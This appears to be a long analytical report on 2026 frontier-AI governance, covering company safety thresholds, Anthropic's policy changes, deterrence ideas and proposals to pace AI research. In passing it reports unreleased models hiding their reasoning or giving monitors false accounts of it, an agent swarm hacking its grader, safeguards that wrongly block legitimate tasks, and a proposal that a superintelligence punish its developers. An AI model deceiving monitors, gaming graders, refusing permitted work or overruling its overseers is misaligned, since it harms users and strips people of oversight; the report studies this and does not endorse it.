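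The cyberattack example works because everyone can see a blackout, and the uncertainty is about how the United States would respond. With AI research, a rival may not know whether the forbidden act has happened, because companies are automating the work gradually and out of sight. Courts can settle what "reasonable" means after the event, but no court would rule on the bombing of a data centre before the other side responded.

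Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that governments could clarify the line in continuing talks, for which the new US-China channel for AI incidents might be useful. Failing that, early sabotage would be a signal to the other side that it had gone too far. The other side could easily miss this signal, because training runs also fail for ordinary reasons, and a victim that does not know it was attacked learns nothing about where the line is. The attacker therefore has to choose between keeping the sabotage secret and using it as a signal.

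Governments could draw the line at computing power, which is easier to observe but has the usual drawbacks of a compute cap, or keep it at autonomous research and let inspectors into the labs. Hendrycks and Khoja favour moving towards verification, and see the threat of sabotage as a reason for states to accept it. This is plausible, but it weakens the claim that MAIM needs no agreement, because without one MAIM has no line that a rival could reliably observe.

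### A pledge to punish defection

In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, David Manheim (2026) proposes a different way to discourage cheating, which doesn't require anyone to catch the cheat in time. He calls for a broad public agreement that anyone who defects from an AI treaty or widely accepted norm should lose more than they gained by it. Companies and governments would still have to negotiate the limits on AI, and this agreement would reinforce whatever they decided.

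Manheim argues that if developers broke an agreement in order to build a superintelligence, and it shared ordinary human values, it would understand their treachery and might punish them or refuse to reward them. The agreement would be so widely known that developers could hardly keep it out of the training data. A government tempted to cheat would therefore have to worry that it would gain nothing even if it succeeded. In Manheim's view, if the system did not care about broken promises, nobody could trust it, and building it would be even more foolish.

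The pledge is attractive because a cheat who fooled every inspector and spy could still be punished later. It reduces *G*, the value of a successful bid, so it would help most where *G* is large enough to make other penalties look small.

The pledge would have little effect on a government that expected its AI to obey orders. Manheim acknowledges that developers might build a system loyal only to them, but thinks this would be disastrous for them too. A government that wanted dominance would probably disagree, and would try to train that kind of loyalty. Punishing a government would also require an AI powerful enough to overrule it, which is one of the outcomes that red lines are supposed to prevent. Manheim claims only that the pledge would shift incentives "at least marginally". It would be easy to try, but governments could not rely on it in place of inspections.

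## Company safety thresholds and the case for continued scaling

Most companies that build frontier models prefer to keep scaling under conditions, with safeguards that get stronger as models become more capable, over a ban or a standoff backed by sabotage. Since 2023 they have written this approach into voluntary policies, and a few governments have turned parts of those policies into law.

### How an if-then commitment works

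In an if-then commitment, a company names a dangerous ability in advance and promises particular safeguards if tests find it in a model. Unlike a compute cap, this places little burden on the company until a test shows some danger.

Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, an idea borrowed from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the chatbots of the time. Level 3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on their own to a limited degree, and required stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic left the higher levels largely undefined.

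If a model was getting close to giving real help with a biological weapon, Anthropic had to test it every three months and whenever its effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold. The tests were supposed to show that the model would stay below the threshold even with six times as much compute, so that it could not cross the threshold between tests. If the model reached level 3, Anthropic needed the level 3 safeguards before releasing it. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, a company that could not keep up with these requirements had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

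The sixfold margin proved hard to measure. In its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) records an October 2024 review that found that the tests in one area had not been designed to establish the margin and that no available technique could predict it with confidence. One round of tests had finished three days late, and some tests had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged that none of this had added much risk, and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. It deserves credit for publishing the lapses, but the same company wrote the rule, failed to meet it, assessed the harm and then relaxed it.

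### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had arranged. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below its thresholds.

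On paper, the companies' safety commitments are close to an international red line, since the signatories came from several countries and agreed to stop in the worst case. But each company chose its own threshold and judged for itself whether it had reached that threshold, and nobody could penalise a company that carried on.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Until early 2026, Anthropic's policy was stricter than most. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a version that did not include this commitment, and gave three reasons for the change in a post the same day (Anthropic, 2026).

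The first was that test results had turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of its quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that they were low-risk, but passing did not show that they were dangerous either. Trials in real laboratories took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. One such trial, which Hong and colleagues published that month, found that mid-2025 models made no significant difference to how many of 153 novices completed a core set of tasks. Anthropic had added safeguards as a precaution, but because it was uncertain about the risk, it had a weak case for asking other companies to do the same.

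Second, governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness than safety. Third, the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that protecting a model's weights from the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have made the higher levels easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

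The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also sets public safety goals that Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as binding. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists one goal that it met three months early: building an automated system to find ways around its biological weapons filters. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, and outside experts must review the report in some circumstances.

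One executive told TIME they saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. TIME also reported a narrower promise by Anthropic to delay development if its leaders thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This promise may never apply in a close race, because if three companies are nearly level, each can honestly believe that it is not the leader, and none would have to delay.

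Anthropic's third reason is the best of the three, because a company cannot keep a promise that depends on help it does not have. The first seems to support stricter rules instead, since a cautious company would want them for training its next model if tests can no longer show that a model is safe. Ambiguity in the tests explains why the pledge failed to persuade other companies, but not why Anthropic needed to be free of it. In April the company clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, as any company can with or without a policy.

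Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any such promise from an AI lab worthless. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments further. This is the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, and Anthropic decided it would no longer promise to hold back alone.

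### Three thresholds side by side

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July and was still in force in early December. OpenAI's policy is called the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is called the Frontier Safety Framework. The table compares one threshold from each company. The description of OpenAI's capability comes from its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra. The other OpenAI entries follow the company's April 2025 framework text, and the Google entries follow Google DeepMind's September 2025 text.

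| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Serious help with making known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | "Critical" cyber ability: finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step | Speeding up AI research so much that AI progress is well above its historical rate |
| Test | Knowledge tests, laboratory trials, expert judgement | Internal tests and expert judgement | Early-warning tests, with an alert level set below the threshold |
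| Required response | Filters on questions and answers, better protection of the weights | Safeguards during development as well as at release | A written case that the risk is acceptable, before release or large-scale internal use |
| Who decides | Anthropic's leaders; a trust that helps choose its board can ask for an outside review | OpenAI's leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group | Governance bodies inside Google |

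None of these thresholds is a red line in the strict sense. They all depend partly on judgement, and in each case people who work for the company make the final decision.

### What companies did at the thresholds

#### Biological weapons

Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards in May 2025, when it could no longer rule out that its newest model needed them. Eight days earlier, it had amended the security standard for that level to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who steals the model's weights. The amendment may have been a sensible correction, but it made the standard easier to meet shortly before it took effect.

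By September 2026 Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its threshold for known kinds of weapon. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher threshold for novel weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that the tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. Anthropic had reworded the higher threshold in May to match the danger it had in mind more closely, so outsiders who want to know whether the models have become riskier have to follow changes in the threshold as well as in the models.

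#### Cyberattacks

OpenAI dealt with its highest cyber threshold much more quickly. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September it had decided that Astra did have them, making it the first model OpenAI had rated Critical. It released the model two days later.

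OpenAI at first limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers and added protections against harmful use and against unauthorised actions by the model itself. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that these protections can mistakenly block customers' legitimate tasks, including long ones unrelated to security.

OpenAI's quick disclosure and the restrictions count in favour of the system, but a rating of "Critical" delayed the general release by less than a month. The framework's April 2025 text had required the company to halt further development at this level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI itself designed and approved the safeguards that ended the wait. The UK AI Security Institute's results on its hardest test network, which supported the rating, came out almost three months after the release.

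#### Automated AI research

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is the closest to the proposed red lines on self-improvement. In February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but wrote that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". In April it clarified that the threshold meant AI doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, rather than doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists a further update to the threshold.

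On 10 November, in a filing for its stock market launch, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, its safety report on Mythos 5.2 had concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. Zinner observes that both judgements can be true, because the first concerns where the company's research is heading and the second concerns a single model.

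Acting on a forecast is a good way to use a threshold because it leaves time to prepare. But under the illustrative red line on self-improvement described earlier, a developer whose model crossed the line would have had to stop using it for AI research until an international authority approved. Since February, Anthropic's policy has not required the company to stop anything at that point.

### The case against legal limits

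Some supporters of continued development think even company thresholds go too far, or at least that governments should not make them compulsory. They cite the benefits of AI, competition with China, the record of past warnings and the danger of giving anybody the power to stop research.

The case for continued scaling rests partly on AI's expected benefits. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promised "an industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance—all at once". Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that February that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Amodei, who does want legislation, emphasizes the medical benefits. He began as a biologist looking for treatments for diseases that had affected his family, and moved to AI in 2014 because he thought it would eventually be the most effective way to speed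 up that work. He thinks the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build the technology.

A rough calculation can test the medical argument for continued scaling. About 60 million people die every year. If, for illustration, advanced AI would eventually prevent 5 percent of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to 3 million more deaths. With 8.2 billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than about one in 2,700. The argument is therefore strong only for someone who thinks a delay would do almost nothing to reduce that risk. It is weaker still against proposals that let doctors and scientists keep using existing models.

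The Action Plan describes a race for "global dominance" that the United States must win. The American lead over China is short enough that fear of losing it is reasonable. Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models in February 2026, and by October it was warning that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched them at exploiting software flaws. If American companies alone had halted for a year, they would probably have lost their lead in that skill. This is a good argument against stopping alone, but not against an agreement that also binds China, unless China could cheat undetected.

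In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He said they had predicted that one leading model would improve itself and leave the others far behind, but several companies were instead close together. His point about competition has held up fairly well, but his dismissal of self-improvement has held up poorly, now that Anthropic expects AI to double the rate of progress.

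A better argument for continued scaling is that companies have released many models far stronger than GPT-4 since the 2023 pause letter, and none has caused a catastrophe. If governments had made GPT-4's level a permanent limit, people would have lost the benefits of those models. An if-then commitment makes such mistakes less harmful, because a false alarm about biology leads to some annoying filters instead of the loss of the whole model. But a few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence of safety. If the risk were 2 percent a year, there would still be a 94 percent chance of no catastrophe in three years.

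**Distrust of a central authority.** Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay AI as Normal Technology that restricting powerful AI to a few approved organisations would concentrate power and leave society more fragile, and that governments should make society more resilient instead.

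The French company Mistral, which lets people download its models, is suspicious of its larger rivals for the same reason. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), it warns of the risk of "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else". This warning is fair when applied to an international agency, and at least as fair when applied to the company policies in the table. Since those statements, the administration has moved some way from its 2025 position, with a White House accord on AI and talks with China.

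### Companies as their own judges

The main criticism of company thresholds is that companies have a conflict of interest when they judge themselves. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Most of the changes look like honest attempts to clarify vague wording, and one gave the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board the power to approve outside reviewers. But a limit that the company can rewrite in a few weeks cannot reassure rival companies, and especially not rival governments.

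Laws have helped less than they might. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. But the company still chooses what goes into the framework, so it has a reason to promise little. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI accuses Anthropic of doing this. In a list of charges that appears in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker "compliance framework", with nothing binding on how it uses models internally. Amodei defends both the separate framework and the February rewrite as necessary flexibility.

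In the same exchange, Amodei listed nine decisions that he thinks made AI safer to Anthropic's disadvantage. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that the company kept its Mythos-class models from general release between February and June 2026, until it had stronger cyber safeguards, and that Amodei believes this probably gave up much of a several-month lead. Amodei calls the strategy a "race to the top", in which a leading company shows that careful development is possible and others follow. There is some evidence for this, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of Anthropic's first.

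Not every company follows. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers gave failing grades to xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from Europe. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and Mistral objects that its method penalises models that anyone can download. Even allowing for this, a voluntary system is only as safe as its least careful member, because a model that helps people build weapons is dangerous whoever made it. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf makes a different criticism, that Anthropic's policy has always concentrated on future catastrophes and neglected the harm that present systems do through ordinary errors.

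### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of racing "to build" self-improving AI "first" despite warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its pledges. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists the dropped commitment to pause and lobbying to weaken safety bills among the centre's charges.

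*AISN #86* reports that more than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They include supporters of most of the rival proposals covered so far, among them Miotti, Aguirre, Hendrycks and the founder of PauseAI, as well as Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible. People who disagree this much cannot have a common plan, so the signatures are evidence of distrust in one company but little guide to what should replace its policy. The statement also singles out Anthropic for falling short of promises that some of its competitors never made.

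In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Nate Soares, the president of MIRI and a signatory, considers the claim that companies cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than others would. He is unsure whether that makes it moral to build something that threatens everyone, but he is confident that anyone who takes on this responsibility must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to force the choice. By this standard, Anthropic's calls for legislation and a slower pace matter more than its safeguards.

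Ten days after the statement, an Anthropic spokesperson defended the company in general terms to Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. The spokesperson said Anthropic had tried to make safety something AI companies compete on and remained true to its vision of AI that puts "safety and humans at the center".

### Models that stay inside the company

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. They said that the strongest unreleased models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some models reportedly hide their reasoning or write a false account of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders expect to find a fix, while others want their employers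 to stop training new models.

Because the sources are anonymous, outsiders cannot tell how common these views are or repeat the tests. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so harmed its own interests, and that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security. Six days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

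The pause went further than any of the company's written thresholds required, which suggests that a company can act responsibly without a binding pledge. But the company can also end the pause whenever it likes. Like the Beijing scheme, a pause on release does not cover models that a company uses only in-house. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A threshold meant to prevent loss of control has to apply to training and internal use, and outsiders can check those only if the company gives them access.

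## The 2026 plans to slow frontier development

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that authoritarian states would continue even if every democracy slowed down, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop. By the end of November, however, he was proposing a legal speed limit on AI research and had postponed his company's next big training run.

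### How pacing became a company position

Anthropic was first, in June, with *When AI builds itself*, which was mostly about how quickly Claude was taking over the company's research. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up the code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast.

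Staff also tested models' judgement by finding 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showing models the work up to that point, and asking what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which knew how each session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64 percent of the time. But when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time, so the 64 percent figure does not show that Claude has better judgement overall.

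Anthropic concluded that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. It thought a pause by one lab would only change which lab was in front. A useful pause would require several leading labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that this was "a genuine call to slow down". He had a point, since Anthropic promised research and discussions about how a pause might work but did not promise to slow its own development.

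In July, *Pacing the Frontier*, now backed by 1,386 employees, made a similar request, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the means of slowing down. It leaves open when anyone should use them. Daniel Eth, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares the request to asking someone not to attach a rocket engine to a car, rather than asking them to step on the brakes.

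Amodei signed, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, also signed and warned that pacing works only if it is international and that a bad version could make things worse. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Several signatories could have slowed their own labs, so by asking for government help they also admitted that they did not want to go first.

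The July attack on Hugging Face made the danger more concrete. METR investigated it, and Amodei drew on the findings in his September essay. The agents behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", sacrificing themselves for the group and trying to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei forecasts that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The claim that other companies are exposed is better supported than this forecast, because Anthropic itself had seen similar but milder incidents.

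In early September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Elon Musk replied "Dario is right" and that Sam Altman told his staff OpenAI was considering a slowdown. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft were also in favour. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips, had publicly opposed a slowdown two days before the essay was published.

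Amodei said he changed his mind because of the attack and the speed at which AI was beginning to build better AI. Both are reasons to think that racing is more dangerous than he had believed, though they don't resolve his January objection that authoritarian states would carry on. In terms of the payoff tables, greater danger can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, but only if the other side sees the danger too. His plan therefore starts with what Anthropic can do alone and leaves China until last.

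### Three steps and a ladder

Amodei's first step is for each frontier company to admit **embedded evaluators** from an outside organisation such as METR. They would check that the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes evaluators with offices, access badges and company laptops. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately and has since begun working with such evaluators.

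In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei expects some of this to need government support because of legal obstacles. In the third step, the United States and other democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's, while keeping export controls on chips. The steps can overlap, and he expects some to be much harder than others.

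The evaluators are meant to make the other two steps possible, because no company will slow down on a rival's word. They may also help set the speed of development. *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*, a Chinese business report by 龙, recounts a CBS interview in which Amodei was asked whether inspectors could keep up with such a fast-moving technology. He replied that inspectors could tell the companies what speed inspection could keep up with, which might become one of the limits on progress.

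That rule would be sensible if the evaluators could enforce it. Under the September plan they can observe and report, but the company decides whether to slow down. METR's work at Anthropic has already shown a weakness in this arrangement, because the company could redact what METR published. Embedded evaluators would be far more useful to a rival or a regulator if they could report a broken rule without the company's permission.

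Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, calls this the first time a lab has committed itself to unilateral measures and considers them modest. Both judgements seem fair if "measures" means steps towards a slower pace. Anthropic had earlier made a much stronger promise, to pause if its safeguards fell behind, but dropped it in February.

For the third step, Amodei ranks possible international agreements from easiest to hardest. The table's first column gives his ranking, and the other two show what can be inferred about each agreement from weapons treaties and inspection tools.

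| Agreement | What each country gives up | What its rivals must check |
|---|---|---|
| Ban narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons | Very little, for most governments | Secret weapons programmes |
| Test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body | Some secrecy and some time | That the released model is the one that was tested |
| Set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement | Part of the pace of its AI research | What AI agents are doing inside each company |
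| Pause frontier development altogether | All progress at the frontier | That nobody is training or doing research in secret |

The agreement that countries would sign most readily would be harder to enforce than some others. The Biological Weapons Convention already bans the weapons in the first row, and the Soviet Union broke it for years without anyone proving the violation. A ban on models helping users make such weapons would be easier to check, because anyone with access to a model can test it by asking for help.

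Most of Amodei's argument concerns the third row. He writes that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. He compares this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

The comparison with missile limits holds better for the incentive to cheat than for verification. A country that accepts a mild limit gives up less than one that accepts a pause, so it has less to gain from cheating. But inspectors could count missiles, while checking a speed limit on research depends on records that only the company holds. An equal speed limit would also preserve the American lead, so China would have less reason than the United States to accept one.

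### The November principles

On 30 November Amodei published a sequel that turned from voluntary steps to legislation. Amodei proposes five elements for a federal law:

1. **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess a new frontier model's risks each time they started training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models.
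3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A much more capable model would have to wait before anyone could use it to improve later ones.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** Models that reached certain capability thresholds could not go ahead without matching improvements in safety and security.

The government could also block a model's release, or even its training and internal use, if the model posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Unlike Anthropic's own pause on releases, this power would cover models that stay inside the company. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for such decisions, so that officials cannot make them arbitrarily or in secret.

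The fourth element is the newest. Amodei thinks it would be dangerous for any company to let AI build its own successors without human understanding, but he considers it unremarkable that AI has helped companies for years with tasks such as filtering data. He wants a practical way to distinguish the two, and suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially.

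The waiting period avoids some problems with the illustrative red line described earlier, which was set at a score of 60 percent on a set of research tasks. Nobody has to decide how much automation is too much. Evaluators get a fixed time to study each model before it affects the next one. The company's safety researchers could presumably use the new model during the wait, while their colleagues could not.

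Anthropic will try a shorter version itself. After training each model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model in research on improving future models' capabilities. It has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment work, and that no security incident prompted the delay. Parekh gives the dates as November to January.

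### What a waiting period would change

The effect of a wait depends on how long a company takes to build each model. Suppose building each model takes 90 days, and work on the next cannot begin until the wait ends and the new model can be used to help. A 14-day wait would then lengthen each generation from 90 days to 104, and a 90-day wait would lengthen it to 180.

| Assumption | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
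|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90-day cycle, work stops during the wait | 4.1 a year | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 90-day cycle, work continues at half speed | 4.1 a year | 3.8 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 30-day cycle, work stops during the wait | 12.2 a year | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |

The second row is more realistic than the first, because staff would keep working with the previous model. If they worked half as fast as with the new one, a 90-day wait would delay their work by only 45 days.

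The third row shows what happens if AI speeds up its own development. A 14-day wait removes about one in eight generations if each would otherwise take 90 days, but almost a third if each would take 30. A wait also limits how many rounds of self-improvement fit into a year, even if AI could design its successor overnight. If every model must wait 90 days before it helps to build a better one, the limit is four rounds. With a 14-day wait, it is 26.

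More detailed modelling gives smaller effects. Lifland (2026), of the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, models the wait in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He assumes that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which he calls generous. In his model, a wait of 60 to 90 days delays the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait delays them by about two and four weeks respectively. All these figures have wide ranges.

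The delays are short because models improve in many small steps, so a model from two or three months ago is not much worse than today's. A company limited to such models would do much the same research two or three months late. The later milestone is delayed more because the lost time accumulates. Amodei had hoped in September that "an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the danger, but on Lifland's figures his waiting period would provide at most five months unless the agency lengthened it.

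Amodei and Lifland also disagree about the pretraining delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Both can be right, since Anthropic could lose a good part of its lead while the research that matters most for safety hardly slows. The delay may still have been worthwhile if the company used the time to make its weights harder to steal.

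The waiting period as described would also be fairly easy to evade. It applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could release a series of individually insignificant improvements. Much safety research is also capabilities research. If an engineer used a new model during the wait to make another model follow instructions more reliably, the second model would become both safer and more useful. An evaluator would have to read what the agents were working on to tell whether the company was keeping the rule, and people would still disagree about whether it was.

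Another weakness of Anthropic's wait is that it binds nobody else. If the company sold a new model during those 14 days, a competitor could use it for AI research before Anthropic did. A law could apply the same wait to everyone, but it would be hard to enforce against a customer in another country.

### Where OpenAI and Google differ

OpenAI accepts much of the plan. Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea", said the company would do the same, and welcomed a federal framework of safety standards. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the six companies that signed the White House accord on 29 September as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. All six have endorsed a document that advocates such steps.

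The companies' positions had already moved closer in July, when Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis each published a plan for regulation. Constantin (2026) writes in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that all three wanted independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about Washington's role. Hassabis proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. Rubio-Licht (2026) notes in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body before the September essay.

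Altman and Amodei differ most clearly over what has to happen first. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Amodei also started without waiting, but he thinks that a joint limit on the speed of development requires government involvement. OpenAI said in September that it would not go public this year while it continued its safety work, whereas Anthropic went public in November.

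Altman is right that a company can admit evaluators, secure its weights or delay a release without anyone's permission. Those steps do not remove the pressure that the employees described in July, because a company that did more than the others would still fall behind. Only a limit that binds every company would remove that pressure, and private companies may not be allowed to agree on one.

### The antitrust problem

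American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to produce less, even if they have good motives. An agreement among AI companies to release weaker models or delay releases looks a lot like that. Amodei therefore asked the government for a narrow waiver covering safety talks.

Within a week of the essay, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that the subscribers treat the leaders' public support for slowing down as an illegal agreement among competitors. The other leaders' quick endorsement of the essay supports the subscribers' claim. But courts usually want evidence of an actual agreement, and several executives can say the same thing in public without having made one. The suit would be stronger if the companies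 had also privately agreed on a timetable.

Even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation. A company's lawyers might tolerate shared tests for biological weapons risks but object to any discussion of release dates, which pacing requires. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about such cooperation in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators on what companies may discuss.

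A law that imposed the same waiting period on everyone would largely avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule rather than making a deal. This is a strong practical reason to prefer the November approach to the September plan's voluntary coordination. Relying on a law also makes its wording much more important, and Anthropic's first attempt at that wording went badly.

### Anthropic's draft bill

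On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill under discussion, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The bill would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that catastrophe was imminent. It would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

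The November essay is stricter on all three points. Amodei now wants either government agencies or organisations they license to test models, and he would let the government block a model that poses an unacceptable risk. He writes that a federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the law.

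The power to block an *unacceptable* risk is much broader than the power to block an *imminent* catastrophe. Suppose tests showed a 1 percent chance that a model would escape human control within a year. A judge could easily decide that this was not imminent, but few regulators would call it acceptable. Under the October text, the government would probably have lost that case.

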